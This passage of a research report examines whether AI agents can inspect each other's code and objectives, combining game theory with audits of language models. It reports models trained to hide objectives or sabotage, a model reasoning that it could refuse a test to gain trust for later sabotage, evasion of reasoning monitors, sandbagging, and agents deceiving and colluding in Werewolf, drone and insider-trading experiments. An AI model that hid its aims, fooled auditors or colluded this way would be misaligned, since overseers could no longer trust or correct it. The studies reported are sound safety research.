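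Agents can even earn less when they can read each other's code than when they can't. In the evolutionary example, two suppliers faced a price of 12 minus their total sales and earned 16 each in the ordinary equilibrium. Suppose they choose quantities in tenths of a unit, and each uses a program that sells 5.9 units if the other program is an exact copy, but otherwise sells enough to drive the price to zero. They then earn only 1.18 each. This is still an equilibrium, because a supplier that switched to another program would earn nothing. Readable programs therefore make cooperation possible but don't determine which equilibrium the principals will choose.

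### Disclosing a value only to a program that will not exploit it

The principals in these games know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to games with private information, which their agents disclose only if the other side's program guarantees that disclosing it won't leave them worse off.

The sealed-offer game from earlier in the report can illustrate the idea. In the equilibrium described there, the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value, v, exceeds the seller's cost, c, by at least 1/4. Now suppose that each side can prove its value, and that both submit a program with these rules:

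1. Check whether the other program follows the same rules and has proof of its value. If not, make the usual sealed offer.
2. If it does, exchange the two values.
3. If v exceeds c by at least 1/4, trade at the price that the sealed offers would have produced.
4. If v exceeds c by less than 1/4, trade at the midpoint between them.

Every worthwhile trade now goes through, and the expected total gain rises from 9/64 to 1/6, the maximum possible. The buyer with a value of 0.5 and the seller with a cost of 0.3, who failed to trade with sealed offers, now trade at 0.4 and gain 0.1 each. Even a buyer with a value of 1, which would do worse with an even split than with sealed offers, now expects 0.297 instead of 0.281. Nobody loses by disclosing, whatever the other side's value. A principal that submits a different program faces the usual sealed offer and can do no better against it than before.

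This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because they assume that neither side can prove its value. Full efficiency here depends on three conditions:

- Every buyer and seller has proof of its value, and nobody can forge it. Otherwise the buyer would go back to understating what it would pay.
- The code that each side reads is the code that will set the price, and it can't pass the value on to anyone who might use it differently.
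- Both programs fall back on the same sealed offers if the check fails, so each side knows what it would get by refusing.

Conditional disclosure avoids the losses that unravelling can cause, because an agent that stays silent still gets its usual payoff. But it requires agents to reveal their code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes as potentially impractical. The paper also says that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

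### A first move seen with a little noise

A counterparty that can't read an agent's program may still see the agent's first move. If agent A moves before agent B and B sees the move, A can sometimes gain by committing itself. In *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), Bagwell found that this advantage disappears if B's view is even slightly unreliable. The game below, between two competing suppliers, has the structure of his example.

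| | B holds back | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **A produces a moderate amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by producing a moderate amount than by producing a lot. If the suppliers choose at the same time, A therefore produces a moderate amount, B competes, and each earns 4. If B sees A's choice perfectly, A does better to produce a lot, because B then holds back and A earns 5.

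Now suppose that B gets a report of A's choice that is correct 99% of the time. If A were certain to produce a lot in equilibrium, B would know this before reading the report and would dismiss a report of "moderate" as an error. B would therefore hold back whatever the report said. But then A could produce the moderate amount and earn 6, so this can't be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, A produces a moderate amount and B always competes. The same argument works even if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

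van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on excluding randomised choices. The game also has an equilibrium in which A produces a lot 99% of the time. B holds back after a report of "a lot" and competes about 51% of the time after a report of "moderate". Such a report is now equally likely to be true or an error, so B is willing to randomise. A earns 4.99 on average from either choice, almost as much as with a perfect view. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in almost all games of this kind, with any number of players, at least one outcome of the noiseless game nearly survives when the noise is small.

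Laboratory evidence favours the critics. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality. The results for experienced players did not support his prediction.

Bagwell's argument also applies to the owners in the previous section who made their agents value revenue in order to influence a rival. If the rival observes the agent's objective with slight error and is already certain what it is, it will treat any surprising observation as a mistake. The owner can then secretly switch the objective back to profit. This problem doesn't arise when the rival observes the objective only some of the time but knows its observations are always accurate, because it then has to believe a surprising one.

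### Seeing a few of a partner's past actions

A counterparty may also have a record of how an agent treated others. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin study a large population of agents randomly paired to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before playing, each agent sees a small random sample of its partner's past actions. Nearly all the agents care only about their own long-run payoffs, but a few follow fixed rules whatever the consequences.

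These few committed agents undermine many of the mechanisms that sustain cooperation in earlier theories. In some of those theories, everyone cooperates until a partner defects on them and then defects for good. If a large population includes even one agent that always defects, the others will assume that the breakdown of cooperation has already begun.

When agents see only their partner's own past actions, the result depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. If it gains more against a cooperator, agents do best to defect on partners with clean records, because those partners are the most likely to cooperate. Partners with bad records are then treated better, so an agent that always defects does better than the rest, and cooperation collapses.

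If defecting gains an agent more against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation can last as long as agents see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see exactly one, and always defect if they see two or more. If they always forgave a single defection, an agent could defect occasionally at almost no risk. If they never forgave one, each defection would lead to at least two more, and defection would spread through the population.

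Heller and Mohlin give an example in which mutual cooperation earns 1 each, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 3. Each agent sees two actions, and the committed agents choose at random. In equilibrium, one in six ordinary agents defects after seeing a single defection. To check this, consider an agent that has just seen one:

- Its partner is a committed agent with probability 1/3, and so will defect with probability 1/6. Defecting instead of cooperating gains the agent 3 if the partner defects and 1 if not, for an average of 4/3.
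- On average, two future partners will see this defection. Each defects in response with probability 1/6, which costs the agent 4, so the expected loss is also 4/3.

The gain and the loss are equal, so the agent is willing to do either.

Heller and Mohlin also consider other kinds of records. The next table applies their results to the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, with three payoffs for a lone defector. It shows whether full cooperation can last if agents see at least two past meetings.

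| What an agent sees of its partner's past meetings | Lone defector gets 3.8 | Lone defector gets 4.2 | Lone defector gets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner did | Yes | No | No |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | Yes | Yes | No |
| What both sides did | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the partner did, but only where the other side cooperated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the original payoff of 4, defecting gains 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium in the first row, but a small group of newcomers can upset it, and only mutual defection withstands them. In the two middle rows, cooperation lasts if a lone defector gains less than half of what its partner loses. The partner loses 3 here, so cooperation lasts when the payoff is 4 but not when it is 5.

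The last row shows that a less complete record can work better. If agents can't see what a partner did to defectors, punishing a defector doesn't show up on the punisher's record, so agents punish more readily. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in every case. All these results assume that no agent can falsify its record.

### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, research on programs that read each other was mostly theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write such programs. To test understanding, they took 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers also removed the comments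 and disguised the names so that the models couldn't rely on them. The table shows some of the accuracy scores.

| Model and method | Original code | Class names disguised | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
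| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names in the code made little difference to the best models' accuracy, so they were relying on the code's logic. All the models did worse on programs that make random choices. Even the best model misclassified one program in eight, and the question was fairly easy, since a program that cooperated for ten rounds and then always defected would count as cooperative.

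In a second experiment, agents built on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent could see the other's previous one, and the programs could read each other while they ran. The researchers gave each agent one of three objectives: to maximise its payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to maximise it by deception where that would help. An agent could see its opponent's code but not the instructions that set its opponent's objective.

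The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one. The researchers ran each pairing ten times and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the programs' tactics.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Even so, they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. All three kinds of agent generally earned the most against cooperative agents, whom the others exploited moderately. Letting agents read each other's code may therefore limit what they gain from deception without stopping them from attempting it.

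The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to their opponents, and GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple strategies like tit for tat, so their cooperation may have depended more on past conduct than on reading code.

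Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. These results come from a single model and three sets of instructions. They acknowledge that the models may have learned about famous strategies in training, and cite an earlier study in which agents trained by reinforcement learning could see each other's workings but did not learn to cooperate.

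### When the behaviour is in the weights

The agents in this experiment had a short program play each game for them. When an AI agent negotiates directly instead, its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. The source code only specifies how to combine these numbers with the input, so two agents could run the same code with different weights, and one might keep its agreements while the other broke them.

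The three ways of conditioning on another program differ in usefulness here. Two agents could check that they have identical weights and instructions, but agents with different principals will usually have different instructions. Proofs are even less promising because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation still works in principle, because it only requires running the other agent. But with ε at 0.05, the agents would have to run each other about 19 times on average before each decision.

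Simulating an agent also reveals more than its next action. A seller that could run a buyer's agent could try different prices until it found the highest the agent would accept. The seller would then know what the object was worth to the buyer, even without seeing the agent's instructions or being able to interpret its weights. To protect this information, a principal would have to restrict how others can run its agent, or have the agent hand the negotiation to a simpler program, as in the experiment. A counterparty that cannot simulate the agent has to rely on what it can learn by inspecting the weights.

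## How far the objective of an AI system can be inspected

The third premise in the case for disclosure is that a counterparty sees an agent's objective accurately. In the formal models, the objective is a single utility function, and an agent that sees it learns all of it. A language-model agent contains no such function that anyone could simply read. At least three things could count as its objective:

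- the written instructions it gets from its developer or user
- the dispositions it acquired in training
- the interest of its principal

An AI agent's instructions can differ from what its training leads it to do and from what its developer wants. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put one of them in charge of a small shop in its office. The agent's instructions, quoted in Simon Willison's blog post *Project Vend*, told it to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), staff nevertheless talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic later added a second agent as a manager, which approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. The company suspects that many of these problems came from training the models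 to be helpful. Anthropic ran the shop partly to find out what goes wrong when an agent runs a business, so even a bad sale could be useful to it.

A customer who had read only the agent's instructions would have expected it to bargain hard, while one who had haggled with it would have predicted its behaviour better but learnt little about what Anthropic wanted. In the models, an agent's objective is whatever its choices aim at, and the nearest equivalent here is the agent's trained dispositions, as adjusted by its instructions. Both the dispositions and the instructions matter, since Anthropic found that better instructions reduced the unwise discounts.

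### Instructions and written reasoning

Instructions are the easiest evidence to disclose because anyone can read them, but they leave out what the model learned in training. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 model sometimes looked up the opinions of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025) prompted the model to show its instructions. They told it to search for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk, so nobody could have predicted the behavior from them alone. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that, when a user asked what the model thought, it reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but was xAI's product, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said.

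A principal may also have good reason to keep its instructions to the agent private, since they may include the highest price it will pay. Even if the principal shares a set of instructions, the counterparty cannot tell from the text whether the agent is using them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal an aim that their actions conceal. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained several models to sabotage Anthropic's work. In one test, an employee without proper authority ordered one of these models to release another AI system, and the model refused, as a well-behaved agent should. But in its reasoning it referred to a hidden goal of sabotage and wrote that, if the order was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more autonomy for sabotage later.

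Evidence from a model's written reasoning may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed the model to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, and fewer violations of safety restrictions overall than with the previous model. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

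A developer can monitor the reasoning of all its agents, but a counterparty normally receives only an agent's messages. A principal would hesitate to share its agent's reasoning with the other side, because in a negotiation that would probably reveal the principal's limit as well as its aims.

### Reading a model's activations

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have developed several ways to extract information from them. One is the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into simpler features that people can try to label. A more recent one, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), translates activations into sentences:

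1. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

Anthropic used this method to look for signs that a model was treating a situation as a test. The signs appeared in 16% of runs in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. They appeared in less than 1% of conversations with real users. If a model behaves better when its activations show these signs, tests will make it look better than it is.

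The descriptions also sometimes mention details that are not in the text. A reader can check for those errors, but the descriptions may be equally wrong about the model's aims, which are much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript. Most importantly, it requires access to the model's weights, which only the developer has unless it publishes them.

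### Behavioural tests and outside auditors

Anyone who can use a model can test its behaviour. Anthropic has published Petri, a program in which one model puts another through many simulated situations and scores the results. But behaviour is ambiguous evidence of an objective. If a purchasing agent overpays, it may value good relations with the supplier, or it may be bad at bargaining. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about an agent navigating a grid. If the agent keeps failing to reach the goal, it may be trying to get there but lack the ability.

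Tests may also be easy to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored Petri's transcripts on how hard they were to tell from real use. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, the average score was 4.6%, rising to 32.8% when the auditor could use instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the unrealistic tests do not seem to have given misleading results in this case.

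A third party could examine an agent and publish only its verdict, so the principal would not have to show its instructions to the other side. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses the access an auditor would need to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture or the trained model itself. The training data alone is typically not enough, because the same data can produce many different models.

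AI systems already undergo some outside inspection. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025, each using its own in-house tests. However, testing a public model covers only what all its users share. It does not cover the instructions a particular user adds, or show whether the agent is loyal to that user.

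### Searching for an objective that someone has hidden

To find out how well these methods work, researchers can train a model to have a secret objective and challenge auditors to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, by exploiting flaws in the grading. They trained it in three stages:

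1. The model learnt from invented documents about some 50 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate.
2. It then learnt to exploit most of these flaws in its answers. The researchers left five of them out of this stage.
3. Finally, it learnt not to reveal its objective.

Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them discovered it.

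The five omitted flaws help to show whether such a model has an objective or just a collection of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and found that it exploited the omitted flaws too. The replica was also harder to question. When made to continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, instead of speaking as the assistant, the original model revealed something about the flaws in 11.4% of samples, but the replica almost never did. A sparse autoencoder found a feature that was active whenever the replica exploited a flaw, though Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether this feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

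Human auditors cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so their results give little evidence of how often audits succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which covers models that deliberately underperform, says that detection rates cannot be estimated from its single team of auditors. AI auditors can replay a game any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI auditor solved the game of Marks and colleagues 13% of the time, and that a system that pooled the findings of many such auditors solved it 42% of the time. These rates may be too high because Anthropic also used this game to develop the auditors.

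These successes required both searching the training data and using interpretability tools. Anthropic found in 2026 that auditors without the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the method that translates activations into sentences, and less than 3% of the time without that method, even with other interpretability tools. An outsider is unlikely to have either the data or the activations.

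The broadest set of detection rates comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026). They gave models 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model to conceal it, which made 56 models. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

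| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation and many messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

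The three best tools in AuditBench don't require access to the model's internals. They rely on prompts written by an auxiliary model, and they hardly helped when the auditor had to write its own. Tools that read activations did worse in AuditBench than in simpler tests. In one of those simpler tests, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that a model trained to answer questions about activations beat every other interpretability method at extracting secrets. In AuditBench, such tools helped with some models but were worse than conversation alone on models with stronger training in concealment. Even with correct evidence, auditors often failed to guess correctly.

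Auditors' success depended at least as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on the auditing tool. Averaged over the tools, auditors identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it. In the hardest group, they identified 22.2%. These models had learnt from examples of the behaviour, and then from examples of concealing and revealing it, and were penalised for revealing it. No tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points in this group.

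AuditBench contains no honest models, so it cannot show how often audits wrongly flag them. Treutlein and colleagues offer a little evidence on this. A researcher and an automated auditor examined five models without knowing which three were saboteurs. The researcher put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three and below 50% for each of the two benign models. The automated auditor's own reports and scores identified only one saboteur, because evidence about the other two got lost among about 2,100 transcripts per model. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and the sample is tiny. An auditor that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time.

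### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate audit can leave a counterparty in doubt. Suppose that an audit flags 80% of exploitative agents and 5% of honest ones, and that 10% of agents are exploitative. Among 1,000 agents, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploitative** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Honest** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

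A flagged agent is exploitative with probability 80/125, or 64%, and an unflagged one with probability 20/875, or 2.3%. The other 36% of flagged agents are honest, and with the same audit that share would rise to 86% if only 1% of all agents were exploitative. If a second audit also flagged an agent, the probability that it is exploitative would rise from 64% to 97%, provided the two audits made independent mistakes. However, two auditors with the same tools are likely to make the same mistakes.

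This may still be good enough to support cooperation. Suppose the auditor publishes its results and the agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report. Honest agents count a loss of 2 for defecting on a cooperator, so they cooperate if the other agent is at least 50% likely to cooperate too. They can then cooperate when neither agent is flagged and defect otherwise. If exploitative agents always defect, they earn about 1.5 on average, while honest agents earn about 2.6. With the other numbers unchanged, honest agents do better as long as the audit flags more than about 39% of exploitative agents.

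Publishing the result of an inspection matters because each agent then knows what the other has seen. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents don't know this, and cooperation breaks down. But honest agents would tolerate an agent that defects only some of the time even if they recognised it, so a public flag doesn't protect them from it.

### How audit results fit the models

Audits provide rough counterparts to the quantities on which the models depend:

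| Quantity in the models | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| How often a clear view comes when nobody is faking (p) | Treutlein and colleagues: three of three overt saboteurs identified with a researcher's help, one of three without |
| How blurred the view is | Treutlein and colleagues: no false alarms for two benign models |
| How often faking succeeds | AuditBench: auditors missed 49% of behaviours in the easiest group and 78% in the hardest |
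| What faking costs | AuditBench: one extra round of training per model, with no estimate of the cost in payoffs |

An audit only loosely matches the clear view assumed in the models. In the models, a clear view reveals the whole utility function, so a counterparty can work out how the agent will respond to any offer. An audit may reveal that an agent flatters its users without revealing the price it would accept. The AuditBench auditors also didn't know which of their ten guesses was right, so a successful audit still left them with only a list of suspicions.

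The rates for faking are just as hard to carry over. A successful deceiver in Heller and Mohlin's model can make its victim believe anything about what it will do, whereas an agent that passes an audit has only avoided suspicion, and its counterparty may still be cautious. Researchers also instilled these behaviours by narrow training, which may make them easier to find than objectives that develop during ordinary training.

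An agent may lose more from being caught deceiving than from developing the ability to deceive. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives deception only if the gain from defecting, which is 1, is no more than the effective cost of deception. Suppose the ability to deceive takes no resources to develop, but an agent loses future business each time an audit catches it. If audits catch 80% of deceivers, a loss of 0.25 is enough to make deception unprofitable. If they catch only 22%, as in the hardest group in AuditBench, the loss must be about 3.5, which is more than an honest agent earns from a whole meeting. Neither figure includes losses to honest agents that the audit flags by mistake. Better detection and heavier penalties can therefore substitute for each other, but a penalty works only if counterparties can recognise the agent, or its principal, when they meet it again.

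### What partial inspection leaves open

An audit covers only the situations the auditor thinks of. One AuditBench behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. Auditors limited to conversation rarely found it, and no tool that worked on the model's internals helped. When auditors could have the model write the user's messages, they found the behaviour in almost every run on two of the models, because many of the imaginary users claimed to work for Anthropic. Herold and Kuzmics showed that objectives that depend on whom an agent meets, like this one, can sustain almost any outcome, including inefficient ones. Such objectives are therefore among the most important for a counterparty to detect, but an auditor that doesn't resemble the group the agent treats differently can easily miss them.

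An objective may also change after the inspection. xAI revised Grok 4's instructions after the episode with Musk's opinions, so anyone who had relied on the earlier version had outdated information. An agent can also change when nobody edits its instructions. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, gave agents one goal, such as reducing the emissions of an investment portfolio, and exposed them to a competing one, such as profit. The longer some agents had first worked towards an intermediate goal, the further their final stated goals departed from their instructions. Their stated goals generally matched their behaviour, so a counterparty could have noticed the drift by asking again. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may drift less.

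Access is often one-sided. A developer has the weights, training data and usage records of its own agents, while an outsider may only be able to talk to them. The results above suggest that the training data and usage records give the developer the greatest advantage, since careful prompting, which outsiders can also do, often worked better than tools that read activations. Two counterparties can also have unequal access. If a buyer's agent runs on a model with public weights and the seller's does not, the seller can study the buyer's agent closely without exposing its own. As the pricing example earlier in the report showed, a seller that can see the buyer's value can take the whole surplus, so one-way inspection may leave the inspected side worse off than no inspection.

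Agents trained to pass inspections may learn to look acceptable without becoming so. *AI Deception* warns that current training methods may have this effect, and the replica of the hidden-objective model shows that it can happen. Before the last stage of its training, the model often revealed its objective under persistent questioning. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the objective, yet it exploited the flaws as much as before. The researchers produced this result on purpose, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

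Suppose that, in the worked example, developers retrain the 125 flagged agents until all of them pass. If half of the 80 exploitative agents among them become honest and the other half only learn to conceal their aims, the audit no longer flags any agents, but 60 of the 1,000 are still exploitative. The chance that an agent with a clean result is exploitative rises from 2.3% to 6%.

An agent may have no settled objective. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can make reasonable guesses about what an animal wants, but researchers still disagree about whether language models have drives and, if so, which ones. The agent in the grid experiment was sensitive to goal-like cues unrelated to its task. In the study of goal drift, agents whose stated goal had changed after a switch of tasks nearly always described a mixture of the old goal and the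 new one. If an agent contradicts itself, an observer may be unable to tell which statement, if either, reflects what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests studying agents that take real actions, because their actions can contradict what they say.

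## Experiments with language-model agents that hide objectives

A counterparty usually has to judge an agent from a few messages in the middle of a deal, whereas an auditor can question it at length. Several research groups have recreated the counterparty's situation with language-model agents. They give the agents private aims or facts, let them talk to one another, and compare what the agents say with what they do.

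### One changed objective in a game of Werewolf

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) had eight agents play Werewolf, a party game about hidden enemies. Two agents are werewolves and the other six form the village. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, one village player (the Seer) learns another player's role, and another (the Doctor) protects one player. Each day the agents debate for up to eight turns and then vote in secret on whom to expel. The village wins if it eliminates both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they are as numerous as the remaining village players.

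Werewolves have to lie to win, so their lies are weak evidence of how agents behave elsewhere. The researchers were more interested in a player whose objective doesn't match its role. In each test, they instructed one player either to pursue only its own survival or to try to make its own team lose, without telling the other players. They ran 30 games for each combination of objective, role and model. The models were Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini, none of which is among the strongest models of 2026.

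The village won 70.75% of games when every player had its normal objective. When one village player's only objective was to survive, the win rate fell by an average of 13.75 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant in only one of the twelve combinations of model and village role, with a drop of 37 points when Qwen 3.5 played the Doctor. But 30 games are only enough to reliably detect falls of about 35 points or more, so the tests of the other combinations may have missed real effects. By a rough calculation, an average fall this large across all twelve combinations would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, even allowing for the researchers' reuse of baseline games.

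A saboteur did more damage, significantly lowering the village's win rate with every model and in every village role, and by as much as 57 points when the saboteur was the Seer. In the reasoning the researchers read, saboteur Seers first earned trust by reporting true findings and then invented evidence against innocent players.

The 57-point loss combines the harm from believing a false Seer with the harm from not having a true one. Even if everyone knew that the Seer was a saboteur and ignored it, the village would win less often than usual because it would have no honest Seer. Fauchard and colleagues didn't test this case.

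Changing the agents' objectives affected what they did in private. A Doctor played by Qwen 3.5 protected itself 5.7% of the time with its normal objective and 38% of the time when its only objective was survival. For Gemma 4, the figure rose from 15.3% to 70.3%. Saboteurs also voted very differently from loyal players.

To find out how visible the agents' objectives were, the researchers converted the agents' private reasoning into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and had a program sort these into groups. The groups largely matched the three objectives. The agents' public messages, converted the same way, overlapped heavily across objectives. How often an agent spoke was not consistently related to its objective, and other players voted against saboteurs about as often as against loyal players. Twice a day, the researchers asked the players whether anyone's real objective differed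 from the one that went with its role. More than 90% of the time, they answered no.

A counterparty that sees only messages will therefore struggle to infer an agent's objective, even if the messages differ on average. With its normal objective, the Seer revealed its role in about 36% of its messages, compared with 20% when it cared only about survival. Suppose that one Seer in ten cares only about survival. If a Seer sends a message that doesn't reveal its role, the probability that it cares only about survival rises from 10% to only about 12%. Even this small update requires the observer to know who the Seer is, and the other players don't know that.

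The messages may still contain clues even though they overlap. Methods of this kind mostly group messages by topic and style, and a false accusation can read just like a true one. The players would need the facts to tell them apart, but this version of Werewolf never reveals the roles of players who have left, whereas a buyer in a market usually finds out eventually whether the goods were as described. The players would also learn more if they could see one another's votes, at least until saboteurs began choosing their votes based on how they would look to others.

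### An agent that shades the facts it passes on

An agent may mislead even a partner that it wants to succeed, unlike the saboteur in Werewolf, which wants its teammates to lose. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with two exploration drones and a coordinator. Each round, the coordinator names some grid squares worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. One drone, Agent 1, sees the values and reports them to the other, Agent 2, which can't check them. Agent 2 then picks a square, and Agent 1 picks from the rest. Both drones have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

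The first round of one game shows why Agent 1 might lie:

| Square | True value | Value Agent 1 reported | Explored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 2 | 0 | Agent 1 |
| (0,2) | 1 | 2 | Agent 2 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| (0,1) | −1 | −1 | Nobody |

The team scored 3, the maximum. If Agent 1 had told the truth, the team could still have scored 3, but Agent 2 would have taken the square worth 2. The lie moved one point from Agent 2 to Agent 1 without lowering the team's score.

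Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 values (56%) that Agent 1 reported were false. The rate in individual runs ranged from 37.5% to 75%. The most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which are just enough to reverse the order of two good squares.

These figures don't show how much Agent 1 gained. Some of its false reports had no obvious purpose. In the last round of the same game, it reported a square worth −1 as worth 1, which could have lost the team points even though its instructions put the team first. A version without a separate score for Agent 1 would show how many of the false reports were mistakes.

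Agent 2 lacked the map, so knowing Agent 1's objective would help it only indirectly. If Agent 2 knew that Agent 1 wanted the best square for itself, it would disregard any claim about which of the two best squares was better. But Agent 1 would still have no reason to lie about which two squares were best, because the team's score comes first. Agent 2 could choose between them at random, and in the round above each agent would then average 1.5 points. As in the earlier example of advice from an agent with a known bias, Agent 2 could trust a vague statement but not a precise one. In the game that Huang and colleagues print, however, Agent 2 always chose the square with the highest reported value.

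### Teams that deceive an outsider

Agents can also work together to deceive someone outside the group. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, studied this in a simulated investment firm. An agent receives a tip about an unannounced merger, and trading on it would be insider trading. The agent decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager, and then answers a direct question about what it knew. The researchers compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and wrote the report. They used seven models and varied the agents' instructions and the pressure on them, with 100 runs for each combination.

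| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Misled the manager in the report, if it had traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, if the report was misleading | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived the manager twice as often mainly because they made twice as many illegal trades. If they had traded illegally only as often as single agents, they would have done all three in about 32% of runs. The gap was widest under what the paper calls existential pressure, where single agents kept up a deception in 36% of runs and teams in 87%.

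The division of labour may explain part of the difference. The first agent's job included passing on relevant private information, so the tip reached the trader as routine input from another agent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Another model classified each report as deceptive or not, so some classifications may be wrong.

The members of these teams had no need to deceive one another. They passed on the tip along with their reasons for each recommendation, and some teams produced a shared cover story. Showing agents one another's objectives wouldn't prevent this kind of deception and might make it easier, since Duclaux and colleagues found that transparency between programs can sustain collusion. Onyame and colleagues reduced deception by training the models on general examples of honest answers, none of them about insider trading. The share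 of team runs with sustained deception fell from 62% to 30%, then to 15% after a second stage in which a small model trained for honesty guided each model's own answers.

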